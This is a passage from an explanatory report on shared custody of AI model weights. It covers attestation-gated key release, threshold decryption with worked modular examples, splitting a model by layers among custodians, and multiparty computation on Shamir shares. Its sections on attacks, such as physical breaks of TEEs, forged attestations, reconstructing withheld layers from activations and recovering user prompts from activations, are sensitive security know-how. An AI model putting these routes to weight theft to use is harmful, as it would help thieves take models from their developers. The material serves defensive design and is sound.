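In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for this kind of key release. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for decrypting them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains the problem it addresses: once the weights leave the developer's servers, the developer has no technical means of enforcing a contract about their use.

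A server called a key broker releases the key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says that the developer and the broker's operator both sign the manifest. The standard calls this operator the custodian, but the operator can release the whole key alone, while a custodian in a k-of-n scheme holds only one share.

The exchange works as follows:

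1. The serving program starts inside a TEE on the customer's machine and asks the broker for the key. The broker replies with a challenge, a fresh value that it will accept only once, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of transport keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a statement that contains the challenge, the public transport key and a measurement of the software, which is a fingerprint that changes if the software does.
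3. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence too. The evidence relies on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip during manufacture, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.
4. The broker checks the signatures, traces their certificates back to the chip makers, and confirms that nobody has revoked them. It also checks that the challenge is the current one and that the manifest lists the measurement. If any check fails, it sends no key.
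5. If all the checks succeed, the broker encrypts the file key with the public transport key. Only the program that made the request can decrypt it, so an intermediary who forwards another machine's valid attestation gains nothing.
6. The program decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPUs.

The second step is harder than it looks, because an attestation normally covers only the software present when the virtual machine starts. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes two programs that start later on the same machine and have identical attestations. Unless a further check distinguishes them, either could fetch the other's key.

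OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte example would need at least 13 of them. OPAQUE also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Serving software would also need reproducible builds, because custodians who review the source code have to know that it produces the measurement they approve.

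The public test suite is more limited. Its 91 cases, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, cover the signatures on the manifest, the conditions for release, custody while the program runs, and models derived from the original. All of them use invented certificates, and none checks a GPU's signature. The demonstration runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary process, with a placeholder instead of a real key. When Siddique tried it, it released the placeholder for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. That is useful evidence that the code applies the rules correctly, but a developer would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

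### Where a quorum could fit

Anyone who controls the broker can release the key to any machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the dangers that confidential computing does not cover. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, points out that a valid attestation does not settle whether a particular release of sensitive model information is authorised now. A quorum of custodians could make that decision, and the designers could build this step into the exchange in several ways.

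The easiest method is to have the custodians sign approvals. The broker keeps the whole key and releases it only after receiving valid signatures from, say, three of the five custodians. This takes little new software, but an administrator who can change the broker's program or read its memory can get the key without the approvals.

Alternatively, the custodians could split the file key with Shamir's scheme. Each custodian checks the attestation, encrypts its share with the transport key, and sends it to the serving program. The program combines three shares inside the TEE, so no broker ever has the whole key.

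In either design, each custodian has to check the attestation separately. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* separates the verifier, which checks the evidence, from the broker, which releases the key. If five custodians all relied on one verifier, an attacker who controlled it could get all five to approve a fake machine.

### Decrypting without assembling the master key

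Threshold decryption lets a developer with many models avoid creating new shares for each one. The custodians hold shares of one long-lived master key, and the developer encrypts each model's file key under the matching public key. A quorum can then decrypt one file key without assembling the master key.

ElGamal encryption is a common way to do this. Using the numbers from the earlier examples, the master key is 5, and custodians 1, 2 and 4 hold the shares 11, 4 and 2. The public key is 64⁵ mod 103 = 93.

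Suppose the file key is 8. The developer picks a random number, 3, and publishes two values. The first is 64³ = 9. The second is the file key multiplied by the public key raised to the random number, 8 × 93³ = 34. Recovering the file key requires dividing 34 by 93³. Since 93 is 64⁵, 93³ equals 9⁵, which anyone who knows the master key can calculate.

The custodians can calculate 9⁵ without revealing the 5. Each one raises 9 to the power of their own share:

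| Custodian | Share | Result sent to the program | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9¹¹ = 66 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 9⁴ = 72 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 9² = 81 | 6 |

The program raises each result to the power of that custodian's multiplier from Lagrange's formula, then multiplies the three. This gives 66¹⁴ × 72¹⁵ × 81⁶ = 30, which is 9⁵. Dividing 34 by 30 modulo 103 gives 8, the file key. This works because multiplying powers of 9 adds their exponents, and the shares times their multipliers add up to 5.

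The three results open only this file key. The developer uses a new random number for the next model, so the custodians have to take part again. They should encrypt their results with the transport key, because anyone who intercepted three could do the same calculation.

Threshold decryption gives up perfect secrecy. Anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can compute the master key from the public key and decrypt every file key without a custodian's help, so the doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves also apply here.

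The master key stays split throughout, but the serving program needs the whole file key to decrypt the weights, and it needs the decrypted weights to run the model. The quorum still protects the master key, and with it all the other models, but the threshold no longer protects the model in service once its file key has been released.

### Approvals at the speed of a data centre

The root key's officers may need two or three days to reach a ceremony. A data centre cannot wait that long each time a machine restarts, and Confidential AI notes that machines in large systems start and stop all the time. The custodians would therefore have to run servers that automatically approve any request satisfying the manifest.

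People would then decide earlier, when they approve a new version of the serving software. A quorum could sign each version of the manifest, and the servers would apply it. This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the choice of custodians less important than it seems. If five organisations run the same broker software with the same rules, an attacker can use a single flaw to trick all of them.

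Reviewing the serving software is also a lot of work. Siddique warns that a measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If an approved program has a function for exporting weights, it still has it after attestation. The developer will usually have written or modified the program, and a regulator may not have the staff to find such a function. Every update changes the measurement, so the custodians have to repeat the review or approve the new version on trust.

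The Weight Custody Manifest also lets the parties withdraw permission. The serving program must renew its authorisation on a schedule or stop and wipe its key. If renewal needed three of five custodians, any three could shut down the service by refusing. But the program itself has to enforce this rule, so it needs a clock that the operator cannot turn back. Siddique acknowledges that a change of state in the reference software cannot prove that a real machine has wiped its memory.

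### Tracing custodians who leak

Some newer secret sharing schemes, unlike ordinary ones, make it possible to identify custodians who sell their shares. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) builds on work that started in 2021. It covers the case where fewer than k corrupt custodians build a device that contains their shares and gives the secret to a buyer who supplies the missing ones. In a traceable scheme, an investigator with access to the device can feed it chosen inputs and work out from its outputs whose shares are inside.

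Traceable contributory secret sharing applies the idea to AI models that several organisations serve together. *TCSS*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the research, describes custodians who jointly create the shared decryption secret without a dealer. If an unauthorised copy of the service appears, an investigator queries it to identify the leakers and produces a proof that outsiders can check. Tracing ten leakers through a device that answers correctly 60 per cent of the time takes about 62 queries.

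Tracing might deter an auditor's employee from selling a share. It is a much weaker deterrent after an authorised release, because someone who copies the weights from the cluster doesn't need the shares. A full quorum can also reconstruct an ordinary file key and sell only that, and the key doesn't reveal which custodians took part because it is the same 32 bytes in every case. Tracing therefore works best against small groups of corrupt custodians, whom the threshold already prevents from recovering the secret without help.

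### One breach after release

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's chips protect the readable weights in GPU memory by controlling access to that memory, not by encrypting it. Confidential mode encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but the GPU needs unencrypted numbers to multiply.

Before the key is released, a thief has to compromise three of five custodians. Afterwards, the thief can ignore the custodians and look for one weakness in the chips, the approved software or the attestation system. A stolen attestation key is especially useful because it lets an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature cannot show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. Five honest custodians could therefore all check and approve the same forged attestation.

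In the earlier illustration, secrecy failed 0.12 per cent of the time for 3-of-5 and 0.0006 per cent for 5-of-7, so two more custodians and a higher threshold k made a breach in storage about 200 times less likely. They barely matter for a model in service, because an independent 1 per cent chance that someone defeats the hardware or the serving software raises the figures to 1.1 per cent and 1.0 per cent.

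If the model is split across four machines, a thief who breaks into one may still get more than a quarter of the weights. If all four machines received the same file key, the thief can use it to decrypt a copy of the whole file. Encrypting each machine's part with a different key would prevent this, and the custodians could release the four keys separately.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers exploited such weaknesses to break the TEEs of current Intel and AMD processors, and SecurityWeek reported that this also defeated GPU attestation. Intel (2025) replied that its protections still did not cover such physical attacks. AMD took the same position and planned no fix, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The publication knew of no use of the attack outside research.

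The makers' position is defensible for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers and other tenants. It leaves a serious gap in shared custody, where the other custodians want protection from the organisation that owns the building. A developer that serves its own model has physical access to the chips every day. The custodians would need guards, cameras and inspections, similar to those for the root key, or they could insist that the machines stand in a data centre the developer does not control.

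Yin and Wang found another gap in the attestation of machines with several GPUs. The operator's software sets up the switches that connect the GPUs, and the attestation does not yet cover that software or the routes it programs. The GPUs encrypt the data they exchange, which reduces the risk, but the custodians cannot verify the whole system they send the key to.

The custodians cannot undo a release if someone has copied the weights. They can change the master key and refuse to renew the authorisation, but neither step affects the copy.

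### The case for attested release

Still, the realistic alternative for a model in service is usually a cluster whose administrators can read everything. Under NVIDIA's threat model, confidential computing should stop staff with privileged access to the host, storage or network from seeing the weights through normal administrative tools. Such staff include many of the insiders RAND's experts worried about. The threat model also covers the theft of unencrypted weights from a disk. A thief who has to defeat a TEE needs more skill and often a way into the building.

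RAND's report on weight theft strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need its two highest security levels, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. But RAND recommends it as part of a larger system, and the state-level attackers those levels are meant to stop are also the most likely to succeed at a physical attack.

Attested release also leaves a record. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for a log of every attestation and key release that excludes users' prompts and the keys. If release requires a quorum of custodians, each can keep a separate log, so the operator cannot quietly delete them all. A regulator could then see that a developer had started an unapproved version or requested the key for twice as many machines as it had declared. The logs would not show what happened to the weights inside the machines.

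The protection can have little effect on speed, though published measurements differ widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared serving with confidential mode on and off on the same machine with eight B200 GPUs, and found that it slowed serving by 1 to 3 per cent when the software was well configured. Tinfoil (2026), which also tested Blackwell chips, found that the time between tokens more than doubled in the worst case, when the service was handling few requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two smaller models on an older GPU.

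| Measured by | GPU | Task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, well configured | 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, standard software | 30–40% less output |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Serving a 397-billion-weight model | 1.0–7.5% less output |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Serving | 13–27% less output |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | Serving many requests at once | 11.5–20.2% less output |
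| Tinfoil | Blackwell | Serving | 1% to over 100% more time between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training | 10–13% slower |
| Tinfoil | Blackwell | Training | 18–32% slower |

Most of the difference comes from how often the processor and the GPU communicate. The GPU calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured 99.8 per cent of normal speed for a large matrix multiplication. But Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Their test program used 181 instructions to produce a token, which took 2.41 times as long as normal. Bundling the instructions into one package reduced that to 1.04 times. Loading a model can also be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load one with 120 billion weights, but reduced that to 8.4 seconds by rewriting the loading software.

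Several of these testers have a commercial interest in confidential computing, and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. The low figures are still plausible, because the explanation fits the measurements and the same software changes help on different chips. An operator who installs standard software and turns on confidential mode should expect a much larger loss.

The eight-GPU machines in these tests have enough memory for some frontier models. The one-terabyte example would take 125 gigabytes on each GPU, and a B200 has 183 gigabytes available. Kimi K3 would need 195 gigabytes per GPU, which is too much for a B200 but fits on a B300. Larger services spread a model over several machines and constantly send data between them. Asad and Grunseid expect confidential mode to make this traffic harder to handle, but they did not measure the effect.

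## Giving each party different layers of the network

Attested release leaves all the readable weights in one cluster, whose operator can then run the model alone. Model splitting instead gives each party a different part of the network, so every party must help produce each token. Martic and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to share control of large models while running them at close to normal speed.

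### Passing the calculation along

In their example, Alice holds the first layer of the network and Bob holds the rest. To run the model, Alice passes the input through her layer and sends Bob the resulting numbers, called activations. Bob passes these through his layers to get the output. In training, Bob also compares the output with the correct answer and works backwards through his layers. He then tells Alice how her activations should have differed, and she uses this to adjust her layer.

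The same method works for a longer chain of parties. In a language model, the last party picks the next token and returns it to the first, so each token requires one trip around the chain. Any party can stop the model by refusing to run its layers. If the parties also train the model together from the start, none of them ever has the whole file, so the developer has no spare copy.

The parties do ordinary arithmetic on readable weights, so total computation barely grows. The activations are also small, since a list of 8,000 two-byte numbers takes up 16 kilobytes per token. Delay is a bigger problem. If five custodians sit in different cities and each step between them takes 20 milliseconds, every token takes an extra tenth of a second, and no conversation can exceed ten tokens a second. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) cites a top speed of six tokens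 a second for earlier systems that ran a 70-billion-weight model on scattered machines. Moving all the machines into one building would remove the delay, but the building's operator could then access every piece.

### The model completion problem

Splitting a model by layers has no secrecy proof, because each party can read its own weights. Martic and colleagues instead ask how much training one party would need to replace the layers it lacks. They assume a strong attacker who has all the training data and every other weight. The attacker sets the missing weights to random numbers and trains the model until it works again.

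They measure the difficulty as a ratio:

hardness = expected training steps to restore a given level of performance ÷ steps the original training took to reach that level

The ratio uses the fastest retraining method available. It cannot exceed 1, because the attacker can always start from scratch. At GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million, a hardness of 0.4 would mean the attacker has to spend about $31 million. That would deter most criminals, but probably not a rival state.

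Nobody can try every retraining method, so experiments give only an upper limit on the hardness. Martic and colleagues tried four methods, including training only the new weights and adding extra weights. Retraining the whole model usually worked best.

### Results on photographs and games

The experiments used two networks that classify ImageNet photographs and three agents that learn by trial and error, two on Atari games and one in DeepMind Lab's 3D worlds. The table shows the median amount of training needed to recover full performance, using the better of the two main methods.

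| Model | Task | Missing part | Weights in it | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | First layer | 34,944 | 0.39 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | Largest layer | 16,781,312 | 0.41 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | First layer | 9,536 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Largest block tested | 6,039,552 | 0.36 |
| A3C | Atari | First layer | 8,192 | 0.66 |
| A3C | Atari | Largest layer | 1,179,648 | 0.33 |
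| IMPALA | DeepMind Lab | First layer tested | 432 | 0.44 |
| IMPALA | DeepMind Lab | Largest layer tested | 3,538,944 | 0.49 |

The type and location of the missing part mattered more than its size. A3C's first layer contains 0.65 per cent of its weights, yet it took twice the resources to replace as the layer with 93 per cent, probably because every later layer depends on the first. The number of gigabytes a custodian holds therefore doesn't determine its bargaining power.

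An attacker who accepts a slightly worse model may need much less retraining. ResNet50 regained 90 per cent of its original improvement with 2 to 15 per cent of the training it first took to get that far. Each block in ResNet50, as in today's language models, adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so a broken block does less damage.

The figure of roughly 40 per cent for the image networks may reflect the training schedule more than the missing layers. Accuracy often jumps when engineers reduce the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights. For AlexNet, the rate was first reduced after 60,000 batches of images in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. The hardness at the 90 per cent level was 0.5 for every layer, exactly the ratio of 30,000 to 60,000. A faster schedule might well have lowered the hardness.

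The game-playing agents were harder to complete because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and gathers little useful experience. Rainbow, the other Atari agent, keeps a record of its last million moves. When its second layer was missing, the hardness was 0.70 with an empty record but 0.39 with the trained agent's record. An attacker could get similar help from a public chatbot, because anyone can collect answers from the complete model.

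### Language models with missing layers

These networks are tiny by current standards. Newer evidence comes mostly from pruning, in which engineers remove layers from a language model to make it cheaper to run and then try to restore its performance.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several small models and retrained the reduced models on the complete models' answers, using a single GPU. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90 per cent of its score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The researchers then retrained all the remaining weights on school mathematics problems. Llama recovered from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent correct, compared with 79.3 per cent before the removal. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent before.

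Long chains of reasoning are even more fragile. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B stopped benefiting from extra thinking time once it had lost two or three layers. Retraining on 10,000 worked examples did not restore this ability.

Cheap repairs therefore fail on the tasks that make frontier models valuable, but a serious attacker would spend far more. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a Llama model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on another 94 billion tokens. It kept less than half of the original's mathematics score. But 94 billion tokens is under 1 per cent of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used for the original, and Minitron's developers reported better results after additional fine-tuning. Pruning also leaves the model with fewer layers, whereas an attacker would add new layers to replace the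 missing ones.

Those new layers need not start as random numbers. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trained models split into six stages of consecutive layers and simulated failures that wiped out whole stages. They replaced each lost stage with a weighted average of its two neighbours and carried on training. With a 16 per cent chance per hour of losing a stage, a model with 1.5 billion weights finished with a perplexity of 17.6, against 16.1 without failures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The method cannot replace two adjacent stages at once, and the first and last stages need special preparation during training. Giving each party a long run of consecutive layers is therefore probably safer than giving it scattered layers.

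Some layers give their holder almost no power. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that removing layer 11 from a small 30-layer model raised perplexity more than 600-fold, while removing any one of ten other layers made little difference. If a regulator held only layers like those ten and refused to take part, the other parties could run the model without them. Holding a layer the model badly needs does not guarantee power either, because the other parties might be able to retrain it quickly.

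The alternative is to withhold some weights from within layers. Martic and colleagues expected such gaps to be easy to fill, because networks can learn to tolerate random losses throughout. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) offers some evidence against this. Its attempt to relearn withheld parts of Llama-3-8B from the complete model's outputs ended with a perplexity above 250, compared with 12.7 for the original. However, this was a single attack, and a better-funded one might do better.

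### What the activations give away

Parties also learn about one another's pieces by running the model. Suppose Alice's layers feed into Bob's, and Bob's feed into Carol's. Alice knows the inputs to Bob's layers and Carol knows the outputs, so together they can train a replacement to copy Bob's piece directly. Each token gives them thousands of numbers to match. Martic and colleagues mention that attackers might have old activations, but they did not test this attack.

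*Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes a pruning method that replaces removed layers with a single matrix, calculated from a small sample of activations without retraining. The matrix restores only part of the lost performance, but Alice and Carol could use it as a starting point.

Activations can also expose users' conversations. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) describes an attack on activations from the sixth layer of GPT-2, whose layers are publicly known. With no defences in place, the attack recovered 63 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia text and 65 per cent of those in computer code. A foreign state that held a model's middle layers might be able to read much of what users wrote.

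### Split layers as a code

In coding terms, the five pieces form a codeword of five symbols. Any combination of symbols is possible, so the minimum distance is 1 and the code cannot recover even one missing piece. One refusal or lost piece therefore stops the model. The code technically meets the Singleton bound, since 5 − 5 + 1 = 1. But unlike Shamir's scheme, in which the dealer hides the secret with random symbols, model splitting uses no randomness, so four of the five custodians can together read four fifths of the weights.

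They cannot calculate the missing fifth from their own pieces, but they do not need those exact numbers, because any weights that make the model work will do. Splitting the model therefore protects it even less than the size of the missing piece suggests.

Giving copies of each piece to several custodians makes the model easier to keep running. Shamir's puzzle about the locked cabinet shows how to reach a threshold of three. With five custodians, the model is divided into ten pieces, one for each pair of custodians, and each piece goes to the three custodians outside that pair. Any two custodians together lack exactly one piece, and any three have all ten.

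| Arrangement of a one-terabyte model | Each custodian stores | Custodians needed | Most that a smaller group can read | Smallest blocking set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate pieces | 200 GB | 5 | 800 GB | 1 |
| Ten pieces, three copies of each | 600 GB | 3 | 900 GB | 3 |
| Shamir's 3-of-5 scheme | 1 TB | 3 | Nothing | 3 |

In the ten-piece design, each custodian can read 60 per cent of the model alone, and two custodians who pool their pieces have to replace only the missing tenth. Shamir's scheme avoids both weaknesses, but custodians cannot run the model by passing activations through Shamir shares.

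### Pieces that stop fitting together

A thief could also collect the pieces over several months. Long and colleagues prevent pieces from different times from working together, much as refreshing does for Shamir's shares. Suppose one piece ends by multiplying by 3 and the next begins by multiplying by 2, for a product of 6. The parties pick a random number, say 5, and change the 3 to 15 and the 2 to 2/5. The product is still 6, but a thief who combines the old 3 with the new 2/5 gets 1.2. For real models, the parties use random matrices instead of single numbers and discard each matrix after use.

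Changing a model with about a billion weights every 30 seconds made it 3 per cent slower and used 10 per cent more GPU memory. When the researchers assembled mismatched pieces, the resulting model performed about as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60 per cent of the training needed to build a model from scratch. The method does not protect against parties who pool their pieces at the same moment. A thief who recorded the activations for the same input before and after a change could also work out the missing matrix. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent, but it may be harder to prevent if a custodian is also a customer who can send the same prompt every month.

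Their system is meant for open networks, where strangers contribute computers and an attacker can keep rejoining under new names. It keeps several copies of each piece so that the model survives when people leave. According to their formula, doubling the copies of each piece in a ten-piece model makes an attacker about 1,000 times more likely to collect a matching set.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* noted in 2024 that little work had been done on splitting models for shared control, and called for demonstrations and tests of how well it works. Long and colleagues have done part of this, although they simulated the network on a single machine. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data markets, splits the model and, to save time, uses multiparty computation only for the first block. Both parties review the results of trial attacks beforehand and call off the deal if the rest of the model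 would leak too much.

Long and colleagues warn that their system could help people run harmful AI services that nobody can inspect or take down. A small group can't stop the model by leaving when every piece has many copies. But if a developer and a regulator each hold the only copy of one piece, either can stop the model, provided that neither can afford to retrain the other's piece.

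## Running the model on the shares themselves

Model splitting leaves each party with weights it can read. Multiparty computation (MPC) avoids this by running the model without anyone reconstructing the weights. Each custodian holds a Shamir share of every weight, and the user's computer splits the prompt into shares too. The custodians calculate with these shares until they have shares of the next token, which the user combines.

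The custodians also have to cooperate to generate every token. If a regulator withdraws after a month, the developer is left with its own shares and no readable copy of the model. Attested release cannot guarantee this. MPC is much faster than in 2018, when Martic and colleagues dismissed it for training, but it is still slow, and it allows fewer choices of k and n than storing the shares does.

### Adding and multiplying shares

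Suppose a weight of 5 has to be multiplied by 3. Five custodians hold 3-of-5 shares of both numbers, modulo 17. The weight's polynomial is f(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x², which gives the shares 11, 4, 1, 2 and 7. The other number's polynomial is g(x) = 3 + 3x + x², which gives 7, 13, 4, 14 and 9.

To add the numbers, each custodian adds their own two shares. The results are 1, 0, 5, 16 and 16, which lie on f + g = 8 + 7x + 3x², so any three of them recover the sum, 8. To double a secret, each custodian doubles their share. The custodians don't need to exchange messages for either operation, or for any weighted sum whose multipliers are public.

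Multiplying two secrets is harder. If each custodian multiplies their two shares, the results are 9, 1, 4, 11 and 12. These lie on the product of the two polynomials:

f(x)g(x) = 15 + 10x + 6x² + 10x³ + 2x⁴

The polynomial has the correct value at zero, 15, but its degree is now 4. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 would get 11 if they interpolated as usual. Recovering 15 takes all five custodians, using the multipliers 5, 7, 10, 12 and 1. The sum is 5 × 9 + 7 × 1 + 10 × 4 + 12 × 11 + 1 × 12 = 236, which is 15 modulo 17.

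Two polynomials of degree k − 1 have a product of degree 2k − 2, so the custodians need 2k − 1 shares to recover it. A 3-of-5 scheme has exactly the five shares it needs, but a 5-of-7 scheme would need nine and has only seven.

*Squares of Random Linear Codes* (2014) describes how multiplying two lists of shares, position by position, gives shares of the product under a different scheme, based on the product code. For a Reed–Solomon code of dimension k, the product code is another Reed–Solomon code, of dimension 2k − 1. Any MDS code works equally well for storage, but Reed–Solomon codes are better for multiplication because they are built from polynomials. When k = 5, the product code of a Reed–Solomon code has dimension 9, while that of a typical linear code has dimension 15 if the code is long enough.

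The larger dimension also reduces the minimum distance from n − k + 1 to n − 2k + 2, so fewer custodians can be absent.

| Scheme | Shares needed to recover a secret | Shares needed to multiply | Smallest blocking set in storage | Smallest blocking set during multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 9 | 3 | Cannot multiply |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
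| 5-of-9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

In a 3-of-5 scheme, then, one custodian who goes offline stops the model, even though the stored weights could survive the loss of two shares. The other four could restart it by converting their shares into a 2-of-4 scheme, again without assembling the weights. Any two of them could then read the model, so a custodian who refused to take part would have weakened its protection. With seven custodians and a threshold of three, the model could keep running with two absent.

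### Bringing the degree back down

A neural network performs many multiplications in sequence, and after the second the degree would be too high for any five custodians to reconstruct the result. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988) solved this in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* with a step that reduces the degree after each multiplication. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently found essentially the same results.

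Dropping the x³ and x⁴ terms leaves the value at zero unchanged, but the remaining coefficients could reveal something about the two secrets, because the coefficients of a product are not fully random. The custodians therefore randomise the polynomial first, in the same way as they refresh shares but with random polynomials of degree 2k − 2. They then remove all terms above degree k − 1, which leaves each custodian with a share of the remaining polynomial.

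Suppose the five random polynomials add up to 3x + 9x² + 4x³ + 5x⁴. The randomised product is 15 + 13x + 15x² + 14x³ + 7x⁴, of which the custodians keep 15 + 13x + 15x².

| Custodian | Share of 5 | Share of 3 | Product | Random addition | Masked product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
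| 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

The custodians can remove the terms without seeing the polynomial, because each new share is a sum of the masked products, each times a public multiplier. Custodian 1's multipliers are 15, 15, 7, 4 and 11, so their new share is 15 × 13 + 15 × 2 + 7 × 12 + 4 × 3 + 11 × 1 = 332, which reduces to 9. To keep the masked products private, each custodian splits theirs into Shamir shares and distributes them. Each custodian then multiplies the shares they hold by these multipliers, adds them up and sends the sum to custodian 1, who interpolates the sums to get 9.

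Any three of the new shares now give 15. For example, custodians 1, 2 and 4 compute 14 × 9 + 15 × 16 + 6 × 1 = 372, which is 15 modulo 17. The shares are ready for the next multiplication.

*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter method that newer systems use. The custodians prepare two sets of shares of one random number, say 6, one on a polynomial of degree 4 and the other on a polynomial of degree 2. Each custodian adds their degree-4 share to their product and sends the result to one custodian, who recovers 15 + 6 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. This custodian learns nothing about the product, because the random number hides it. The same custodian then shares the 4 with a new polynomial of degree 2, and everyone subtracts their degree-2 share of 6. The secret is now 4 − 6 = −2, which is 15 modulo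 17.

Neural networks suit this method well. Most of their computation is multiplying a long list of activations by a column of weights and adding up the products. The custodians can do all the multiplications and additions on their own shares and reduce the degree once at the end, so a column of 8,000 weights needs one reduction instead of 8,000.

### Thresholds above the limit

Ben-Or and colleagues proved that the limit for perfect secrecy holds for every method. Any function can be computed by n players with privacy against groups smaller than n/2, but some functions cannot be computed with privacy against groups of n/2. Their example is two players who each hold one bit and want to know whether at least one of the bits is 1. A player whose own bit is 1 already knows the answer and should learn nothing about the other bit. Without computational assumptions, every protocol for this leaks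 extra information to one of the players.

Seven custodians who want a threshold of five can still multiply if someone prepares random numbers for them in advance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, explain the usual method, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991. The custodians receive shares of two random numbers and of their product, say 2, 6 and 12. To multiply 5 by 3, they reveal the differences 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 − 6 = −3. They then compute shares of

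12 + 3 × 6 + (−3) × 2 + 3 × (−3) = 15

Every multiplication in this formula has at least one public factor, so the degree never rises and five shares are always enough.

The weak point is whoever supplies the random numbers. A supplier who knows that the first number was 2 and hears from a single custodian that the difference was 3 can work out that the weight is 5. Two people could then break a 5-of-7 scheme. The custodians can produce the random numbers themselves, but with a threshold this high, doing so requires computational assumptions. Goldwasser and Levin, for example, built a protocol that tolerates a dishonest majority. It uses oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver reads one without revealing which.

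These limits apply when custodians follow the protocol and only pool what they see. If custodians may also send false values, the protocol by Ben-Or and colleagues requires that fewer than n/3 of them be dishonest, so protecting a model against two saboteurs takes seven custodians instead of five. Later protocols raise the limit back to n/2, but they require more checking and have a tiny chance of error. Zhang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both assume that everyone follows the protocol, but a rival state that held a share might prefer to corrupt the answers.

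### From floating point to a finite field

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which store a few significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A finite field has no decimals, exponents or rounding, so the custodians have to convert every weight to a whole number by multiplying it by a fixed power of two and rounding the result.

With a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, the weight 0.15 becomes 9,830 and the activation −2.5 becomes −163,840. Their product is −1,610,547,200, and dividing it by 65,536 twice gives −0.375, as expected. But the field must be large enough to hold the product. Zhang and colleagues choose a field of 2³¹ − 1 or 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, depending on the case. In the smaller field, the upper half of the elements represents negative numbers, so the range is only about ±1.07 billion. The product would wrap round to 536,936,447, which the software would decode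 as 0.125. This much precision therefore requires the larger field.

Each element of the larger field takes eight bytes. If the one-terabyte example uses one byte per weight, it has about a trillion weights, and each custodian's share grows to eight terabytes. GPUs also lose much of their advantage, because their fastest circuits multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so software must build each 61-bit product from many smaller ones.

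After each multiplication, the custodians must divide by 65,536 again, or the numbers would soon become too large for the field. This division needs its own exchange of messages because the custodians can't just drop the last digits of their shares. A share looks like a random number, and its last digits are unrelated to those of the secret.

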